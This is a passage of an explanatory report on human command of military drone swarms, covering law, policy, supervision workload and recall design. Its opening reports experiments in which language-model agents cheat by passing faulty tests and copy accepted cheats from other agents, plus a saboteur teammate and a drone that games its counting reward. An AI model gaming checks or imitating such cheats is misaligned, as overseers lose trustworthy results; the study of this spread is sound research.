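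Catching the cheat was therefore not enough while other agents could still read it, and a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, so clearing an agent's memory between tasks may reduce cheating.

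Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% after three rounds, but when they posted warnings it reached only 12%. By then Vaid no longer controlled which agents had cheating neighbours, so the experiments that altered the record are better evidence of cause. The spread depended heavily on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

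One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that mixing models might slow the spread, but Vaid did not test this because every network used copies of a single model.

Other cases give mixed evidence on whether misconduct spreads between agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false mathematical proofs that spread through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in another incident the agents may have been trying to cheat before they found one another's messages. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), language-model teams lost little performance on survival-ranking tasks when one member tried to sabotage them, probably because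 discussion diluted its extreme answers. That saboteur offered its teammates only a worse answer, whereas the cheats in Vaid's experiments gave them a way to pass.

Vaid's result would apply to a swarm only if the drones' software changed its behaviour after seeing what teammates had done. A drone that runs fixed flocking rules can follow a bad neighbour off course, but it can't learn new behaviour from it. The shared record would also have to show how a teammate got its result, and an automatic score would have to reward the wrong behaviour. Search drones that ran language models, shared their methods and earned credit for each vehicle reported might meet these conditions. The car-park habit could then spread to drones that had been searching properly.

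### Turning a commander's words into swarm tasks

The publicly documented military role for language models is narrower and lies between the commander and the swarm. DIU's notice for the Orchestrator contest does not specify language models, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies the Pentagon had selected to compete on voice-controlled swarm software. Two unnamed people said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

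That limit keeps the language model away from the weapons, but a translation error could still misdirect every drone. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to search a valley and stay away from the village, and the software omits the instruction about the village. All the drones would receive the same incomplete order from an authorised source and carry it out correctly, so checking one another would not reveal the error.

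Different software on the drones would not help either. Defense One (2026) notes that the fleet may include drones from different makers, but all of them would depend on the same translation. The commander has the best chance of catching the mistake before the order goes out, if the software first shows the tasks and limits it has derived and waits for approval.

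## Command authority in doctrine, policy and law

A commander who approves such an order answers for what follows, even if the software has left something out. Military doctrine separates this responsibility from the practical work of directing a force. Command is the lawful authority to give orders, together with the duty to answer for their results. Control is the means of exercising that authority, such as radios, displays, reports and staff. (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use "control" more narrowly, for the way tasks reach a swarm's members.)

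Authority over a drone is distinct from control of it. An enemy who hijacks a drone controls it, but its commander still has authority over it. A commander whose radio link fails likewise keeps authority over the whole swarm but can no longer control it. Armed forces generally teach that commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility, so they have to decide beforehand what a force may do when nobody can reach it.

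### Mission command and the trusted subordinate

Many armies direct human soldiers through mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century, when battles changed faster than messengers could carry orders. The superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn, without destroying it, so that the brigade can withdraw. The lieutenant finds that enemy vehicles can ford the river upstream and moves half the platoon there. The captain never mentioned the ford, but guarding it serves the purpose of the order.

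The lieutenant can also question the order. If refugees are crossing the bridge, the lieutenant can report this and ask whether the plan still stands. The lieutenant must refuse a plainly criminal order.

Several people have proposed commanding swarms in a similar way. Enloe's flock would work from a general order, and General Donovan wants plain-language orders that state effects and constraints, which is close to how mission orders work. The practical case is strong, since a commander cannot direct fifty drones one by one, and a jammed swarm needs some basis for continuing to operate.

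The Pentagon's Law of War Manual holds that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people and that a weapon cannot have obligations. On this view, a swarm is equipment, and an officer who launches it is using a weapon, not delegating a decision.

The analogy is useful for writing orders but much weaker as a reason for trust. A captain trusts a lieutenant partly because people can recognise situations that nobody trained them for. Trust in a swarm comes from tests and may not extend beyond the conditions tested. A captain with four lieutenants also gets four separate judgements, which twenty drones with the same software cannot provide. A swarm will question an order only in circumstances that its programmers foresaw. For example, they would have to anticipate people appearing on the bridge for the software to ask for confirmation.

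Mission command also makes a compromised member harder to notice. Any departure from an ordered route is suspicious, but when a drone may choose its own route, an operator who sees it change course may assume that it has found a better one. A commander who gives a swarm more discretion therefore needs to know more about the reasons for its actions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the previous version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023),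 Scharre, who led the group that drafted that previous version, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's defence against missiles leaves far less time for judgement than a search for vehicles in a town. But a commander cannot learn from the directive how much judgement a swarm requires.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A swarm whose operator selects one column of tanks could be semi-autonomous, even if its drones divide the tanks among themselves. The same swarm would be autonomous if it were ordered to destroy any tanks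 in a valley.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against equipment such as missiles. The 2023 text extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Scharre points out that people no longer have to be close enough to an exempt weapon to shut it down by hand.

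The earlier text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), differs on several points that matter for a compromised swarm.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as required | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Interference | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Unauthorised parties interfering with the system's operation |
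| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not select new targets by themselves, unless senior officials approve the design | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |

Scharre considers the new testing standard softer, though it may be more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. Testers must allow for an enemy's countermeasures and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a particular concern in swarms. They must also check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, and this check might catch a faulty update. Before fielding the weapon, its owner must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. In a swarm, the same capability could be used to send a bad update to every drone just as quickly.

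The directive's wording on interference is now broad enough to cover a spoofed drone, which someone has interfered with but not taken control of. Its definition of failure also names jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and coding errors, so it covers spoofed, hijacked and misaligned members. However, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and its testing rules do not mention faults that spread from one vehicle to another.

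The missing rule on lost communications matters for swarms because an enemy is likely to jam their links. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected, unless senior officials had approved a different design. The 2023 text lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure but has no equivalent explicit rule. The definitions probably preserve much of the rule's effect, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and any such mode can trigger the senior review. Officials could approve such a drone under either text.

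The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed swarm cannot get that input, so it would have to stop. But this safeguard depends on correct information. If false satellite signals place a drone five kilometres from its true position, its software may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is actually over a town.

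### The 2026 dispute and the Senate's proposed rules

The 2023 directive was still in force in mid-2026, but its definitions were disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

Swarms expose one such gap. Suppose an unarmed scout drone selects a truck as a target and sends its position to an armed drone, which attacks without human approval. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles like the scout, and the armed drone did not choose the target, so reviewers who looked at each drone separately could miss that the pair works as an autonomous weapon. The sensible reading of the directive treats the swarm as one weapon system, but the text does not state this explicitly. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard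 Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules on 10 June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The department would have to record failures and near misses in a central repository.

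The records would help investigators tell a deceived drone from a hijacked or faulty one. Manual control is less realistic for a swarm because one person can take over one drone but not fifty at once, so the fail-safe would probably have to be a common order to stop or return.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to slow these weapons down. Its proposals would give the Pentagon's operational testing office much of the work of checking that weapons perform as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposals are not binding unless they become law.

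### British, NATO and Chinese positions

In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's defence ministry rejected weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording lets the amount of involvement vary with the circumstances. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for clear human responsibility and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles include a nearly identical requirement on disengagement and deactivation, which Directive 3000.09 repeats.

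In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, as China seems to intend, very few would qualify. A swarm with a working recall signal would fall outside the category, even if an enemy could easily jam the signal.

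### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a possible set of rules.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". This wording suits swarms better than the Pentagon's because it would cover the scout and the armed drone together. ThePrint reported that the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

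The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. States responded to it at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the report a "monumental result" and said it included a requirement for human control and judgement. Austria said a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, and wanted to negotiate a treaty. Britain and China welcomed the report and supported further work under the convention. Russia accepted that people should control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and saw no need for new restrictions. Türkiye, in another United Nations transcript, denied that the text required constant direct control or created any new legal standard.

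The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By two in the morning on the last night, "protocol" had become "instrument". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. On 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying whether it would be legally binding.

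Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but the specific objections he reports from that night all came from Russia. Ziegler (2026), a law professor in Lausanne, likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The existing law of war still applies to swarms, but no treaty specifically governs them.

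### What meaningful human control would require of a swarm

Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Diplomats have tended towards weaker terms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at the September talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

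The search drone that keeps counting the same parked cars fails the tracking condition because its behaviour no longer responds to the commander's reason for the search. A hijacked drone fails it more obviously, since it responds to an enemy's reasons. The tracing condition might fail even when every drone works properly. For example, a commander might rely on a swarm that uses W-MSR to avoid obstacles, without knowing that the filter can discard a warning from a single drone. The commander would then be responsible for a risk he or she does not understand.

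Neither condition requires a person to approve every movement or even every attack. People could exercise meaningful control mainly by choosing where, when and against what a swarm may operate. But these limits exist largely in software that a hijacked drone may no longer run. For control to survive a hijacking, at least some limits must work independently of the main computer, as in RoboRebound, where separate chips can cut off a robot's motors.

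In a working paper on a binding treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Since 2021 it has also called for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The second ban could rule out some armed swarms that coordinate emergently, since their behaviour is hard to predict.

### Who answers for a hijacked or misaligned member

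If an enemy hijacks a drone and flies it into a hospital, the hijacker and the hijacker's state are most clearly responsible, much as if enemy soldiers had captured a gun and fired it. The original commander may also be at fault. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a commander who knew that the enemy had captured a drone with valid keys, but kept the armed swarm flying without changing the keys, might well have breached that duty. An operator who ignored a clear alert could share the blame.

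A misaligned member is a harder case because there is no enemy to blame. War crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally require intent and knowledge, and a commander who expected the swarm to work properly may have had neither. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. But software cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not easily extend to a drone that makes a mistake by itself.

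Developers may have been careless without intending harm. In the United States they also have some protection from lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier whose system has a badly specified goal might meet all three tests if the government approved that goal.

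The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon leaves nobody we can fairly hold responsible. The programmer may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, the commander could not foresee what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, he concludes using such weapons would be wrong.

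Critics reply that people remain responsible for choosing to use a weapon they cannot predict. An officer who sends a poorly tested swarm over a town has taken a foreseeable risk, even if nobody could foresee which house it would hit. Ordinary weapons also malfunction, and the law does not treat every resulting death as a crime. This reply works well when somebody knew of the danger or should have, but less well when hundreds of people each made a small, reasonable decision and the fault came from how those decisions combined.

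The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. A state is already responsible for violations by its armed forces, and it cannot avoid that responsibility by showing that no single soldier was to blame. This rule closes much of the accountability gap in law, but victims can seldom sue a foreign state over its conduct in war and may depend on its willingness to pay.

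Uncertainty about the facts may be a bigger obstacle to assigning responsibility than the law. Whether a drone was hijacked or misaligned largely determines who should answer for it, and the side that owns the drone usually holds the best evidence. After a strike on civilians, that side would have an interest in blaming a hijacker. Outsiders could not easily check that claim without records of what the drone received and how it chose its target.

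### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Most combatant commands direct forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. The armed services recruit, train and equip those forces. The new command would have "service-like authorities", Vincent reported, so it would also do some of the services' work. Special Operations Command has a similar mix of powers and usually provides forces for regional commanders to direct.

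According to a memo that Vincent obtained, the new command's approved mission is to work with industry and the rest of the military to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces. The mission does not give its commander authority over every swarm in combat. The regional commander would probably still direct a swarm in the Pacific through subordinate officers. In June, the Senate committee had proposed a similar command whose duties included "operational employment", so Congress could still give the new command a larger part in operations. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

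Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command as it does to the others. The command could still influence how officers use swarms, because Hegseth wants it to combine purchasing and operations, and the services are creating careers for robotics specialists. Common training might help commanders better understand what their swarms can do. Common purchasing would make it easier to require the same logs and stop functions everywhere, but it could also put the same faulty software into swarms under every regional commander.

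## What a commander can still do once a swarm is deployed

Even with common stop functions and better training, an officer would have only a few ways to influence a swarm in flight. The officer can give it new tasks, approve or refuse its attacks, and pause or recall it, but all of these need a working radio link. Limits set before launch still apply without a link, as do instructions for what the vehicles do if they lose contact, but the officer has to settle both before knowing what the swarm will meet.

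### Limits on area, time and target

A commander can confine a swarm to an area, set a time by which it must finish, and restrict the kinds of target it may attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that fighter pilots already work this way when they search a "box" for targets that nobody has located yet. The box does not determine where a pilot or drone goes inside it, so it influences a swarm's behaviour only indirectly.

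In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone chose its own target within such limits. It flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. According to *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, people also set the other parameters and pressed the button to start. They kept a pilot on standby but did not need one.

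The people in charge set the area the drone could search, and the software chose which vehicle to hit. This is real control, but it requires them to accept in advance any target the software might choose in that area. That is easy on a test range, where everything has been placed deliberately. The radio link also stayed up throughout, so the standby pilot could presumably have stepped in. The test is therefore good evidence that the software could finish the job alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if the software made a mistake and nobody could interrupt it.

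The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at Karlskoga with no operator involved during the pursuit. The aircraft and target vehicles differ from those in the other account, so it may have been another flight. If a more important target comes into view, the software can switch to it without human approval. Both accounts concern a single drone, but a swarm could make many such choices at once.

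Limits on area and time work best against misalignment. The search drone that keeps counting the same parked cars is wasting time, but it stays inside the district and stops when the mission ends. A spoofed drone may leave the area while its software calculates that it is still inside. A time limit should still work when the drone's position is false, provided the drone takes the time from its own clock and not from the spoofed satellite signal. A hijacked drone may ignore any limit that only its main computer enforces.

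A limit on target types depends on the software recognising them correctly. An order to attack only armoured vehicles offers little protection if the software mistakes a tractor for one. Scaleout acknowledges that camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles make its detection models less reliable.

A swarm's architecture affects where the limits should be stored. In a leader-follower swarm, every follower needs its own copy, or a leader that strays will lead the others out of the area. In a consensus swarm, the limits should not be among the values that members exchange, so that no false value can widen the area. A stigmergic swarm benefits most from limits because its movements are the hardest to predict, and its members can at least ignore any mark outside the area.

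Limits also go out of date. A valley that was empty at take-off may contain refugees two hours later. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but the swarm then has less time to find anything, and the commander has to launch more often.

### New tasks in flight

To change a swarm's task, a commander needs a link, enough time for the order to take effect, and some understanding of what the swarm is doing. The number of vehicles matters less than how the commander tasks them. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), an interview in the US Army's acquisition magazine, Scharre said that a person who tasks vehicles individually can handle only a single-digit number, much as a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty. If the person tasks the swarm as a unit, he said, the number is "basically limitless".

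Robotics researchers call the individual limit fan-out, and a common estimate of it is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The number of vehicles one operator can manage depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work well without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If each vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can manage five. Longer neglect times raise the number, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an operator who can neglect a swarm for long periods may lose track of the situation, become complacent and get out of practice.

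*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) gives an example of tasking a whole swarm. The user draws on a touchscreen to show where the ground rovers should be and how densely. Each rover receives the drawing and works out its own part in it. The drawing is the same for ten rovers or a hundred. The user then watches the rovers' positions and plots of the swarm's progress, and draws again if necessary.

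Armed forces have adopted the same division of labour. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI explains in *The Army has received its first swarm drones* that the operator decides what should happen and the software determines how. Jennings reports in *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* that, according to the minister, Saab's system lets a single soldier control up to 100 small drones.

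Scharre's "limitless" applies to giving the order but not to checking the result. A person can tell a thousand drones to search a district as easily as ten, but cannot examine a thousand flight paths for the one that makes no sense. A display that summarises the swarm makes checking harder. If it shows only where most of the vehicles are, one hijacked drone in a hundred hardly changes what it shows.

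In a leader-follower swarm, a commander only has to send a new task to the leader, but a leader hijacked by an enemy could acknowledge the order and give its followers a different one. In a consensus swarm, the order needs its own channel, because a filter such as W-MSR would discard a new destination as an extreme value if it reached only one member. An operator could steer a stigmergic swarm by editing its shared map, but each vehicle would respond only once the changes reached it. A misaligned drone may follow the new order without serving its purpose. For example, if an officer tells the car-park drone to search the next district, it will probably return a count of the fullest car park there.

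### One person and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence on supervision comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that tested swarms of air and ground robots at Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the workload of the people who directed one team's swarm. An algorithm estimated each commander's workload during the missions, and the researchers compared these estimates with an overload threshold.

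Oregon State University, where Adams works, announced that one person could supervise more than 100 robots without "an undue workload". Adams gave a more qualified account in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. She said that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind.

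A few minutes of overload may not matter in a search, but an enemy who can choose when to act could exploit them, since a false value can spread through a consensus swarm in seconds. The commanders also belonged to the team that had built the system, so they knew it far better than an ordinary soldier would. The study measured workload, not whether an overloaded commander would notice that one vehicle was supplying false data.

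The phrase "one person" also leaves out the considerable help that person gets. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan but did not direct the swarm. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, watched what happened and advised the commander. The other roles were health engineer, field operations officer and support staff. The team arrived at this arrangement over five large field experiments. It makes sense for dealing with a compromised member, because someone other than the busy operator can watch the vehicles' condition.

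Combat missions have used far fewer drones per person. A typical mission with Ukraine's Swarmer software uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Its crew is a planner, a navigator and an operator, who can abort the mission. In January 2026 the American company Auterion ran a live-fire test in which one operator directed three drones against three targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports the company's claim that the same design can grow to "hundreds". The software may be able to grow that far, but a test with three drones is no evidence that one operator could keep up with hundreds.

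Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention another arrangement, in which a person stands by and the swarm requests guidance only when it needs it. This would greatly reduce the person's workload, but it relies on the swarm to detect its own problems, which a spoofed or misaligned member usually cannot do.

### When intervening early makes things worse

A swarm sometimes performs better if its operator waits before giving a new command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues named this "neglect benevolence" in 2012. It can therefore be a mistake for an officer to act on the urge to correct a swarm as soon as it does something odd.

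Delaying an order may work better than sending it at once, because a swarm takes time to settle and an order that arrives before then may reach its members when they are badly placed to follow it. Suppose twenty drones are flying north past a hill, ten on each side, and will rejoin in 40 seconds. The operator wants them to go east. If the order goes out now, the ten on the western side turn towards the hill, have to go round it, and lose their links with the others. Regrouping might take two minutes. If the operator waits 40 seconds, all twenty turn together.

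*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can learn this kind of timing. Volunteers watched a simulated swarm change from one shape to another and chose when to redirect it to a third. With practice, they came close to the best possible timing. They did better when the display showed the quantities on which the swarm's members were trying to agree.

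This is encouraging, but the swarm in that experiment had no compromised members. When a member is compromised, waiting does harm because the false information keeps spreading. An operator who sees a swarm drifting west may be watching a normal adjustment that will correct itself, or the early effect of one stuck drone. The operator should wait only in the first case, but the two may look the same for the first few seconds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts think people are unusually good at recognising patterns in group movement. They also note that noisy or missing data can hide the pattern, and jamming produces such data.

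One solution is to use different rules for different orders. A new route can wait until the swarm settles, but there is little reason to delay an order to hold fire, because it does not change where any drone is flying.

### Approving an attack

Most publicly described armed swarms still leave the decision to attack with a person. The Decoder reports that once an operator authorises an attack, Swarmer's drones decide among themselves which one will strike and when. In Auterion's test, according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, the operator assigned objectives and authorised force while software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), citing The Telegraph, describes a more autonomous British trial in Wales, in which eight drones found their own targets and a human gave only the go-ahead.

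Human approval stops an error only if the person has time to look and can see information beyond the software's own conclusions. If a swarm submits a target every five seconds and an operator needs 20 seconds to check one properly, then after ten minutes the operator has checked 30 of 120 targets and 90 are waiting. The operator can let the queue grow, which wastes much of the swarm's speed, or spend only five seconds on each target. Suppose one target in fifty is wrong and a careful check catches four errors in five. Among 1,000 targets, the operator would still approve four wrong ones. If a hurried check catches only one error in five, the operator would approve sixteen.

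A commander may have wrong information as well as too little time. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew, with very little time to decide, relied on that mistaken classification when they chose to fire.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people share such work and may have prepared some of the targets long before. One strike, which was not a swarm attack, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings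 and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes that reliance on AI was a cause and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders cannot say whether a person with more time would have stopped the strike.

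Some armed forces have tried letting drones attack without human approval. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a test in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the test to two years earlier. Small Wars Journal describes it as a one-off and reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step.

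A companion discussion by Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that when AI selects and attacks targets by itself, investigators will find it harder to establish who decided what, and why. This is a good argument for keeping a person in the decision, but a five-second approval would not make the investigators' work much easier. When a swarm has to act faster than anyone can think, as in defence against incoming missiles, tight limits set beforehand may give the commander more real control than a stream of hurried approvals. In a town, where the main danger is hitting the wrong people, it is better to slow the swarm down enough for somebody to check. Human approval is sometimes possible in defence too. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in a US Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026, a turret built to stop drones used a weapon that a person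 had to authorise.

Each kind of compromise weakens human approval of strikes differently. A spoofed drone may show its operator a real enemy vehicle but attach the wrong coordinates, sending the attacking drone somewhere else. This is a particular risk in swarms like Swarmer's, where one drone finds the target and another attacks it. A hijacked drone will not wait for approval unless separate hardware locks its weapon. It could also send the operator false pictures. A misaligned drone's operator sees only the targets it submits, and may approve each one correctly without learning what the drone passed over.

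These risks arise in every architecture, but at different points. In a swarm with a leader, the approved target passes through one vehicle, which can change it for all the others. In a consensus swarm, the members may agree on a slightly different target after the operator has approved the original. In a stigmergic swarm, a target mark may remain after the facts that justified its approval have changed. Limiting each approval to one target, one place and a few minutes would reduce all of these risks, but the swarm would need new approval whenever the target moved.

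### The recall dilemma

In September 2009 the US Air Force lost contact with an armed Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan. The drone flew on towards the border, and a crewed fighter shot it down. That would hardly work for a swarm of fifty small drones, so the swarm's owner has a strong reason to want a single command that stops them all.

An enemy could forge the command that disarms a swarm and use it in the middle of a battle, or block the command to keep a malfunctioning swarm going. Building the swarm without such a command removes the danger of forgery, but then nobody can stop the swarm.

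Nuclear planners argued about the same problem. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting nuclear missiles with a receiver for a coded signal that would destroy them after an accidental launch (*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-Armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*). Test missiles already carried a similar device. The main objection was that an enemy who obtained the code could destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight. Less is at stake with a conventional swarm, and its drones fly for much longer than a missile, which leaves more time both for a commander to recall them and for an enemy to send a false recall.

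Authentication is the usual defence against forgery. The commander signs the recall with a secret key, and each drone carries only the means to check the signature, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its contents to forge a valid recall. A number or time in each message stops an old recall from working twice. The main difficulty is managing the keys, because soldiers have to load the right ones into every vehicle and protect the secret one at headquarters. If an enemy gets into the commander's own network, false recalls will carry a real signature. Requiring two people to sign would make this harder, but would slow down a recall that may be urgent.

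Signatures do not help against jamming, because a drone cannot check a message it never receives. The answer is to make the swarm need permission to continue, rather than an order to stop. RoboRebound, the audit system that shuts down misbehaving robots, uses expiring tokens in this way, and a commander could issue permission to use weapons that lapses after a set time. If each permission lasts ten minutes, a drone flying at 20 metres per second can travel 12 kilometres before its permission expires. A one-minute permission reduces that to 1.2 kilometres, but then an enemy can disarm the swarm by jamming it for a minute, without forging a message.

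Treaties have long required some weapons to expire. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The 1996 protocol on landmines allows at most one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and requires a backup that leaves no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. No comparable rule exists for drones. A self-destruct system that failed one time in ten would leave five armed drones from a swarm of fifty, so a backup matters for drones too.

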